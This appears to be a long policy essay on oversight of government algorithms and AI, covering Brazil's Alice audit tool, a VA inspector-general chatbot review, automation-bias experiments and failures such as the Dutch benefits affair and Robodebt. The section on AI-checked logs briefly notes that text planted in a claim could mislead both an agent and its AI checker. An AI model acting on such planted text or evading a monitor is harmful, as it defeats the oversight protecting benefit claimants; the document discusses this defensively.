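
Auditors recorded an analysis for 14% of the alerts, though they or the agencies may have settled others informally. Alice screened every purchase it collected, but people documented reviews of fewer than 2% of those the CGU could audit. The p in the earlier coverage formula should therefore count the checks that auditors finish. A legislature that counted screened purchases instead might conclude that the office needed fewer auditors, when it needed more people to read alerts.

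The estimated savings also depend on how they are measured. Between 2019 and June 2022, agencies suspended or cancelled tenders worth 9.7 billion reais after alerts from Alice. The financial benefit for 2019 to 2022 was a little over 1.3 billion reais by the CGU's own method. Most of the larger figure does not represent savings, because an agency can correct a suspended tender and issue it again.

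The CGU made Alice available to all auditors in 2015 but let each unit decide whether to use it, and by 2018 it had fallen into disuse. Some auditors feared that it would steer them towards certain tenders and away from others with problems, and mandatory audits already filled their time. The CGU concluded that the technology was adequate but that no standard procedure obliged anyone to act on the alerts. It then connected Alice to its audit management system, and use recovered.

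The TCU, which received a copy of Alice in 2016, still needs specialists to review the biggest purchases. SAI Brazil's *ALICE 360 V2.0* (2025) lists aircraft leasing ($116 million) and specialised medicines ($162 million) among one month's largest categories, and suggests that Alice could send such cases to auditors with the right expertise.

Alice might flag a tender for a fraud-check model if the conditions favoured one vendor, but it could not estimate how many honest claimants the model would flag. The CGU itself separated the use of technology in audits from the auditing of information technology. In 2012 it created one small team to do both, and that team later became two units, one for each task.

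### An inspector general who used the chatbot under review

In *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined how medical staff used two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The inspectors also used Copilot Chat to review their own interview transcripts, documents, questionnaires and observations, according to an appendix.

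The review found a gap in the department's safeguards. Of the 135 prompts staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were for clinical work, mostly drafting notes. The department already treated Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact. It had not done the same for the chatbots, which its AI leaders compared to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

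The inspectors also searched a reporting system that receives about 180,000 accounts of medical errors and near misses a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the chatbots caused no harm, because the reporting form had no category for AI and nothing in a patient's file marked text that a chatbot had written. The inspectors had access to the records, but the department had never recorded the information they needed.

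For error rates, the inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes by Elham Asgari and colleagues, which found a hallucination (invented information) rate of 1.5%. Clinicians considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The inspectors relied on documents and interviews and did not test either chatbot. They could have run a few hundred old appointment transcripts through the chatbots, using the shared prompts, and asked doctors to mark anything invented or left out.

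The review was fast by the standards of AI audits. It began on 14 October 2025, stopped for more than three weeks during a government shutdown, and still produced a public safety warning on 15 January 2026. VA OIG does not estimate how much time Copilot Chat saved, so the review's narrow scope may explain its speed better than the tool does. The department started bringing patient-safety staff into its AI governance before the final report came out in June. But its target for completing all three recommendations is April 2027, and staff can keep using the chatbots until then.

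When the inspectors used AI themselves, they worked from standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed, checked the output against the original material, and cited only that material. Checking a summary against the original should catch an invented quotation, but it is less likely to catch an omission, because an inspector who looks up each statement in the summary has no reason to read the part of the transcript that the chatbot skipped. In the Asgari study, omissions were more than twice as common as inventions, though a smaller share of them were serious.

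The VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) decided that its use of AI was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for its decisions. This familiar argument is fairly convincing here because the inspectors went back to the evidence, but they were judging their own use of AI. According to VA OIG's *Compliance Plan for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), an internal committee approves each new use and can withdraw approval. Keeping the prompts and outputs with the rest of the evidence would let an outsider repeat the work.

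*VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reported in September that the office was also using Copilot Chat in audits of medical facilities. This may free inspectors for other work. They have plenty, since the department's inventory lists 367 AI systems (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems*).

### Why agents strain one-off approvals

Most of these checks rely on a system doing roughly the same thing from one month to the next. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software and choosing the next step itself. An agent in a benefits office might read a claim, look up the claimant's address in another database, write to her employer and draft a decision.

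For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipality. The officials said that separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility can veto a project. Project teams consult these units when they start something new, use a new kind of data, add a feature or move from a prototype to the next stage. The officials also said there is little continuous oversight after approval.

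Relations between the two sides were often adversarial. Some officials said teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to the reviewers. Only one of the six knew of an AI oversight body with formal authority in their organisation.

Agents strain this arrangement because they trigger reviews far more often. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 claims a day and takes 20 steps on each, or 40,000 steps a day. If one step in a thousand uses data in an unapproved way, the data-protection unit would have 40 new questions a day, where a conventional project might raise a few a year. The unit could approve everything in advance, which would make its veto nearly meaningless, or it could delay the agent.

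Agents also work across departments. If an agent uses records from three departments, each may assume that another is monitoring the agent. An auditor later has to work out which department was responsible for each step, and may not be able to if nobody recorded the steps.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend giving much of the daily oversight to the staff who work with an AI agent, while a central unit coordinates and keeps some checks of its own. Screens for ordinary staff should use the language of their work, and technical teams should have separate tools. Agencies also need a manual fallback, because many processes still run partly on paper or old software that an agent's logs won't cover. But officials interviewed for the same study said that staff outside digital units had few technical skills and already had too much to do.

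Six interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and the officials interviewed all came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated. They mainly described oversight of ordinary digital projects, so the conclusions about AI agents are largely an inference. The inference is plausible, since the problem follows from the number of decisions an agent makes.

### Logs that other software checks

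If people can't review every step, software could, as in Forethought's logging proposal. For the benefits agent, a log would need to record each instruction, the data retrieved, the tools used, the model version and the result. A second AI system would check these records against the rules and pass suspicious cases to a court or a congressional committee. Making the logs federal records would limit an agency's freedom to delete them.

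Such a system would cover every decision, as Alice covers every purchase it collects. It could also detect patterns that are not visible in any single file, such as an agent denying claims from one town unusually often. Forethought notes existing attempts to audit companies that use large amounts of AI labour, and wants to adapt them for classified government work.

A flood of false alarms is the most predictable problem. If a share r of the steps breaks a rule, and the checker catches a share s of those violations but wrongly flags a share f of the lawful steps, then:

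share of alerts that are real = r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose agents across a government take a million steps a day, and ten of them are unlawful. A checker that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one lawful step in a thousand would produce nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take about 250 hours a day, or the full working day of more than 30 people. To reduce this to three or four people, the checker would have to wrongly flag only one lawful step in 10,000.

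Oversight bodies could read a sample of alerts, or rank them by how much harm the flagged step could do. They would still miss some violations, and an official who knew how the ranking worked could keep an abuse just below the threshold for review.

Using AI as the checker creates other weaknesses. If one company supplies both the agent and the checker, both may apply the same rule incorrectly. An outsider could also put text in a claim that causes both to make errors. An agency could leave the most sensitive steps out of the log. Even if the log is complete, a committee can't use it to detect an unlawful programme if it lacks the clearance to read it.

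The logs would also hold medical, financial and police records in easily searchable form. If the president's appointees controlled the logs, the government could use an oversight system to monitor citizens. Keeping each agency's logs separate and recording every search would reduce that risk, but the separation would make patterns across agencies harder to find.

The proposal seems worth trying first in benefits or tax offices, where auditors can compare the alerts with cases they have examined by hand. It would add to the work of inspectors general, GAO and congressional staff, at least until false alarms became less frequent.

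### Independence and money in the United States

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those for Defense and Veterans Affairs. A 2022 law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general. In September 2025, a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the officials, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

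The offices survived, and the one at Veterans Affairs still published the critical review of the chatbots, even though its new inspector general, Cheryl Mason, had been an adviser to the department's secretary. We can't tell from one report whether inspectors have become more cautious, because outsiders can't see which reviews an office decided against.

GAO works for Congress and has been better protected. Its last permanent head, Gene Dodaro, finished a 15-year term in December 2025. By law, a bipartisan congressional panel recommends at least three successors to the president, but *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reported that this process failed. Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the OMB official who had described how widely agencies were giving chatbots to their staff. A Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process, according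 to *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (Heckman, 2026).

Ueland is OMB's deputy director. GAO audits agencies against OMB's AI memos and sometimes criticises OMB itself, so as head of GAO he would be judging rules from the office he helped to run. He told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and that he had barely discussed the job with OMB's director, Russ Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). His 15-year term would outlast this presidency by more than a decade, and a president alone can't dismiss the head of GAO. Those protections would make him freer to criticise Trump, but they would also make a poor choice very hard to undo.

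Heckman (2026) reports in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* that the committee had advanced Ueland's nomination by 1 December and that the Senate was preparing to vote on it by the end of the year. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, was keeping Ueland out of a group vote on many nominees, so the Senate would have to consider him separately.

GAO's budget has held up better than its selection process. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting it almost in half, but Congress kept it at about $812 million for fiscal 2026. A bill for fiscal 2027 would raise it by nearly 6% (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). The civilian AI inventory grew much faster, by 69% in 2025, but AI is a small part of what GAO audits, and GAO could move staff from other subjects.

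Even an office with all five kinds of capacity can lack power. In September 2026, GAO concluded that Trump could not lawfully withhold more than $800 million past the end of the fiscal year. Freking (2026) reported in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, expected the courts to have the final word. The dispute did not involve AI, but a GAO finding that an agency was misusing an AI model would have the same limits.

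Congress has had no technology agency of its own since it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. It relies on GAO, which set up a science and technology team in 2019, and on a few specialists in members' and committee offices, some of whom come through fellowships such as TechCongress. Forethought recommends expanding these fellowships and reviving the old office. A separate office would also give lawmakers an alternative to GAO if GAO became less willing to criticise the executive.

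### Expansion in Greece and Spain

Greece's audit office is a court whose judges have constitutional protection, so a government can't easily remove them. The court is building a new information system with AI tools, according to *Harnessing Real-Time Analytics for Public Accountability*, an article in the journal of the international association of audit offices. The money comes from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which stops paying out at the end of 2026, and Greece will have to maintain the system afterwards. The project uses AI to strengthen auditing, but the court will need other skills to test a ministry's AI model.

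Spain set up a new AI supervision agency in 2023, a year before the EU AI Act became law, so it had specialists in place earlier than most member states. But the agency belongs to the ministry responsible for digital policy, which also promotes AI, and most of the duties it will enforce on public authorities don't begin until December 2027. The United States has a large and experienced audit office, but its independence is in doubt.

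Smaller countries can share some of the cost. The EUROSAI audit used common questions, so Albania and North Macedonia didn't each have to invent a method. Audit offices could also share test software and the few specialists who know how to use it, as long as each office kept the legal right to see its own government's records.

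## Experiments on officials who supervise algorithms

Many rules for government AI, including the EU AI Act, rely on a person who reviews the output. If reviewers usually accept what the software suggests, these rules protect people much less than they seem to. Auditors can confirm from paperwork that an agency has appointed a reviewer, and researchers can test reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

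More American welfare programmes now depend on officials who supervise algorithms. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that states increasingly use AI to reduce caseworkers' workloads, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards.

Automation bias means following a computer's output even when it is wrong. Selective adherence means following only the outputs that fit what one already believes. If an honest woman had a high fraud score, an investigator with automation bias would stop her payment, while one who adheres selectively might stop it only if she belonged to a group he already distrusted.

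### Advice that matches what officials think

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments conducted in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told that it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

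The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so officials may already have differed from the public.

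These experiments measured automation bias by comparing how often officials followed advice from algorithms and from human experts. An official who followed bad advice from both equally often would show no bias on this measure, but the teacher would still be harmed.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested 124 Dutch police officers on a familiar task. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each chose which of two locations they would go to in order to help seal off the area. A mock AI system recommended one of the two. Sometimes the recommendation matched police experience, such as a spot near the motorway after the cash-machine robbery, and sometimes it didn't.

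Officers' trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged about 5.3 for recommendations that matched their professional judgment and 4.9 for those that didn't, an estimated difference of 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). The paper concludes that officers trust AI when it confirms what they already thought, but 4.9 is well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, so a 0.38-point gap corresponds to only about 10% higher odds.

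Neither location was clearly wrong, so the experiment can't show whether officers would catch a mistake. It does suggest that they would be least suspicious of a mistake that matched their own judgment, which is a problem if the AI was trained on past police decisions.

### Correct and incorrect chatbot answers

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how a chatbot's wrong answers affect caseworkers. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps but don't decide the claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

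Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with a chatbot averaged 70%. The least accurate chatbots raised scores by 8 percentage points and the most accurate by 27. To measure the damage from wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen one:

| Questions | Correct without a chatbot | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
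|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the accuracy at which a chatbot starts to help:

break-even accuracy = (score alone − score after wrong advice) ÷ (score after right advice − score after wrong advice)

On hard questions, a chatbot helps caseworkers even if it is right only one time in five. On easy questions, which caseworkers mostly answer correctly by themselves, it has to be right more than about 81% of the time, a rough figure based on four questions. Even so, a chatbot that improves the average score could make staff worse at routine work.

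The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. They also rejected a lot of good advice, scoring only 76% with chatbots that were at least 96% accurate. Telling them to be more sceptical would have prevented some errors and caused others.

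### From short tasks to daily casework

Many studies of automation bias use people with no stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the other nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Experiments on the public therefore probably exaggerate how often professionals defer to a computer.

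Short experiments can also make reviewers look more careful than they would be at work. A participant who sees many wrong answers in an hour has reason to stay alert, while an investigator whose software has been right for months may stop checking. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of reliable systems. Use of a tool may also change over time. *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, included a 14-week trial in real work and found that use tended to decline.

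The strongest evidence from real cases comes from child protection. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, in the United States. Supervisors received an algorithm's risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later referrals for maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

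Supervisors who had the score therefore seem to have made better decisions than those without it. But the researchers did not plant errors in the scores, so the result doesn't show what supervisors do when a score is badly wrong.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on historical data and had too little information about the context. They seldom changed their decision to match the score. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing*, based on interviews with front-line officials, likewise found that most combined an algorithm's output with their own judgment, although people may not notice or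 admit that they defer to a computer.

The difference between these caseworkers and those with the chatbot may be due to what else they knew. A child-protection team has a case file and can argue about the family, while a caseworker facing an unfamiliar rule has little basis for questioning a confident answer. An investigator who sees only a fraud score and a recent change of address is more like the caseworker with the unfamiliar rule. Results from short tasks are therefore most worrying for jobs where the reviewer has no independent information.

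### Whether human review excuses bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies also do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. For example, an agency can answer criticism of a fraud model by pointing out that an investigator makes the final decision. If the model then accuses honest people, the agency and the vendor can blame the investigator for not catching the error.

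Green's claims have some support. American agencies have removed the high-impact label from systems on the ground that people make the decisions, and human review failed to prevent some of the best-known failures of government algorithms. The child-protection experiment counts against the broadest version of his first claim, because supervisors there used a score to good effect. It counts less against his second claim, because an agency could still cite human oversight in general to defend a much worse score.

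Defenders of human review reply that agencies should do it better, for example by changing the interface so that officials record their own decision before they see the computer's. Officials can still change their minds afterward. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan before they saw feedback from a language model, then changed their prescribing for more than half of their patients. But a record of the first decision lets an auditor count how often the AI changed a decision and check whether the change was for the better.

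Another common proposal is to have the AI explain its recommendations. In half of the conditions in the Dutch police study, the AI gave a reason for its recommendation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway. The estimated effect on trust was 0.13 points and not statistically significant. More trust would also be the wrong goal when the advice is bad. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word, so that a caseworker who has time to read it can check the answer.

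The best evidence for training comes from military cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to the wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

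West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the researchers did not assign the training at random. The cadets also did much better during practice (77% correct against 52%), and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The adjustment may not remove all of these differences. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably includes people who were already right and had no reason to switch, because the number of trials it is based on is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice.

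Reassurance about the adviser still influenced the cadets after training. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The researchers had decided at random whether the advice was correct, so the description did not indicate its accuracy. A vendor's sales claims could have a similar effect on trained officials. Few agencies in the US inventory report established operator training for their high-impact systems.

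Reviewers need time because correcting an error usually takes more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An agency that buys AI to clear a backlog will find it hard to give reviewers more time for each case.

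Some policies require officials to record their reasons when they overrule an algorithm. This helps auditors, but it also makes agreement the easier choice, which the data-labelling experiment suggests is risky. Requiring reasons for agreement too would treat both choices alike. Even then, officials may decide first and find a reason afterwards, as Eiermann and colleagues think the child-welfare workers did when they criticised the algorithm.

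Green would shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the agency's case before it went ahead. For a fraud model, the evidence could come from a test like the one in Los Angeles, using the agency's own investigators and some deliberately wrong scores.

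### A trial of audits

Experiments on individual reviewers can't show whether an agency behaves better when it expects an audit or has to publish its results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, call for research on the organisational and institutional problems that biases in the use of algorithms can cause. An audit office could study its own effect by introducing audits to agencies in stages, in random order.

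Suppose 40 county benefits offices in one state use the same fraud model. The state auditor can't examine them all at once, so she audits ten every six months and gives each group six months' notice. Every office gets an audit eventually, and none has reason to complain about its place in the order. A year after the first notices, she has audited 20 offices and has not yet notified the other 20.

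A separate team then takes 100 flagged claims at random from each office and counts those in which an investigator wrongly stopped a payment. With n offices in each group and a standard deviation of s between offices, the smallest difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × s × √(2 ÷ n)

If the share of payments wrongly stopped has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across offices, a trial with 20 offices in each group could detect a difference of about 4.4 points, such as a fall from 10% to 5.6%. Reviewing 4,000 files at two hours each would take about four people a year. Also measuring this share before the first notices would help the trial detect smaller effects.

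The six months of notice would show whether the prospect of an audit alone changes behaviour. To test disclosure, the auditor could publish the error rates of half the audited offices, again chosen at random, and send the others their results privately. With ten offices in each group, she could detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more, so she might miss a modest effect of publication.

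Offices still waiting for their audits may hear about them and improve early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Managers could also reduce wrongful stops by telling investigators to clear nearly everyone, so the team would need to sample cleared claims and count the fraud among them. The team should return a year after the last audit, because investigators who were careful while they expected a visit may go back to accepting the score.

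## What happened after government algorithms failed

A trial could show within a few years whether audited offices make fewer errors. Case histories cover longer periods and can help test the common claim that governments build oversight mainly after scandals. Forethought relies on a version of this claim when it advises reformers to have proposals ready for the next crisis, citing the 1978 US surveillance law that followed a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies.

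Four dates matter in each case: when the government started using the system, when someone first recorded a warning, when the public found out, and when a lasting new check began. The warning dates are the least certain, because earlier warnings may exist in unpublished files.

### Computerised files in the United States

American officials were arguing about government computers long before they bought AI. In 1965, advisers proposed a national data centre that would combine statistical records from many federal agencies. At congressional hearings in 1966, witnesses warned that the centre could end up keeping a file on every citizen, and Congress never funded it.

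Agencies built their own files anyway. The Army collected reports on civilian protesters and stored some of them on computers. In 1967 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began Operation CHAOS to search for foreign influence on the anti-war movement. The operation's computer index eventually held about 300,000 names. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the Army's programme in a magazine article in January 1970, and Senator Sam Ervin held hearings on it in 1971.

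In 1972, the US health department appointed a committee on computerised records. Its 1973 report proposed that agencies keep no secret record systems, let people see and correct their own records, and get consent before using data for a new purpose. Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act, which President Ford signed on 31 December 1974, less than five months after President Nixon resigned. Watergate probably won the bill the votes it needed, but the committee had started on the principles before the break-in, which fits Forethought's advice well.

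The New York Times exposed CHAOS nine days before Ford signed the act. In January 1975 the Senate created an investigative committee under Frank Church that documented decades of spying on Americans by the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976. Two years later the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act created a special court to approve foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

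Both laws are still in force but have weaknesses. The Senate's version of the Privacy Act would have created an independent privacy commission, but the final law created only a temporary study commission. As a result, people who think an agency has broken the act generally have to sue. In 2025 unions and retirees sued to keep staff of the Department of Government Efficiency out of Social Security records. The Supreme Court let the staff have access while the case continued.

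After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised some wiretaps without the surveillance court's approval. The public learned of this in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress changed the law to permit much of what he had done. The court, which was created after an earlier scandal, didn't prevent this one, but it did give critics a clear rule to point to.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

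Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and costs, and the tax administration checks the claim later. From 2013 the administration used a risk model, trained on past applications, to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and low income could also raise the score. The official who opened a file could not see why it had received a high score.

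The checks did so much damage because, under the repayment rule, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid €200 of her own share of the costs might have to repay all of it. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and many fell into debt or lost their homes. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of them with migrant backgrounds.

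The model was only one cause of the harm. In some of the worst cases, investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it. Judges also upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. If an auditor had tested the model in 2014, they could have discovered that it treated foreigners differently, but fixing the model would have left the rule in place.

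In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits department, wrote a memo stating that the department had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not act on it, and Parliament saw it only in 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the department's handling of the same cases in August 2017. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL brought the affair to wide attention in September 2018, while members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept demanding documents.

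The country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019. The data protection authority found in July 2020 that the tax administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The main responses have lasted to different degrees:

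| Response | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Resignation of Mark Rutte's government, January 2021 | The same four parties formed another government under Rutte a year later |
| Compensation, with at least €30,000 for each recognised victim | Officials were still settling claims in 2025 |
| Public algorithm register, December 2022 | As of 2025 it rested on government policy and not on a dedicated statute |
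| Algorithm unit at the data protection authority, January 2023 | It coordinates the work of other regulators and publishes regular reports on risks |

The resignation got the most attention abroad but probably changed the least. The register and the unit created ongoing work, but neither can order an agency to stop using a model just because it looks risky. The data protection authority can do that under privacy law, and it already had this power when the tax administration was using nationality.

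Not all other agencies checked their own models. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, had used a risk profile since 2012 to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. In June 2023, journalists reported that students with migrant backgrounds were far more likely to be accused. DUO had kept using the profile for more than two years after a Dutch government resigned over a similar problem. The new algorithm unit was only five months old when the journalists' report came out, so it would be unfair to blame it for missing the case. The government apologised in 2024 and later set aside €61 million for repayments.

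### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's records often gave only an annual total. If a recipient did not supply payslips, the system divided that total by 26 and used the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and correctly claims A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight:

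average income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

benefit at that income = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

alleged debt = 13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

She had no income while she was claiming, so she owed nothing, but averaging moved half of her wages into the months when she was unemployed. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but people who claim unemployment benefit seldom have them. She then had to prove the debt wrong, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had closed years before.

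None of this required machine learning, and a reviewer could have found the error by hand. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The first version started in July 2015 and the automated one in 2016. By December 2016, newspapers and online campaigners were publishing the stories of people with false debts.

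Existing oversight bodies examined the scheme but did not stop it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and criticised the way the scheme treated people, but did not call it unlawful, partly because officials had withheld important information. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that year that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Because the tribunal didn't publish such decisions, other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn of them. An outside law firm raised the same legal problem in a draft opinion in 2018, but the department never asked the firm to finish it.

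The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. It agreed to repay what it had collected, and in 2020 it settled a class action. In September 2025 a later government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

After winning the May 2022 election, Labor set up the Royal Commission it had promised in opposition, an inquiry with power to compel evidence. In July 2023 the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government accepted all 56 of her recommendations, at least in principle, but rejected her further suggestion to end the special secrecy of cabinet documents, which had helped hide the legal advice.

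Parliament has enacted some of the reforms. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024 and must publish decisions with significant implications for the law or for administration. The legislation that created it also revived a council that watches for systemic problems in government decisions. A privacy law of December 2024 requires organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make significant decisions. That duty starts on 10 December 2026, ten years after the false debts became news.

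Holmes also recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions and a body with power to monitor and audit them. These two reforms would do the most to prevent another Robodebt. The government held a consultation that ended in January 2025, but Parliament had enacted neither reform by the end of that year.

### Canada's directive

Canada wrote rules for automated decisions without a comparable scandal. Its immigration department began using software in 2018 to sort some visa applications. That September, researchers at the University of Toronto warned that such tools could discriminate against migrants. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that sets rules for federal administration, was already drafting its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. Officials may have been more cautious because the government's Phoenix payroll system had mispaid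 tens of thousands of public servants since 2016.

Under the directive, a department has to fill in a questionnaire before it uses a system to make or support decisions about people. An online tool converts the answers into a score, and the score places the system at one of four levels:

| Score | Level | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | The system |
| 26–50% | II | The system |
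| 51–75% | III | A person |
| 76–100% | IV | A person |

Higher levels also bring stricter rules on outside review, explanation and approval. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the tool takes 15% off the system's score. A system that scored 55% would then drop from level III to level II, where it can decide without a person. A department can therefore earn permission to automate a decision partly by documenting and consulting well, even though a wrongful refusal would be just as serious for the person refused.

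Canadian departments mostly assess themselves, and by 2025 they had published only a few dozen assessments. The directive doesn't cover national security systems, and it didn't stop the national police from using Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against billions of photographs copied from the internet. Officers began using it in October 2019, and the force admitted this only after press reports in early 2020. The Privacy Commissioner found in 2021 that the force had broken privacy law. The directive predated this scandal, but the police set up a unit to review new technology after the commissioner's finding.

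### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. An Iranian prosecutor counted 156 dead. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, 15 of them six years old (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

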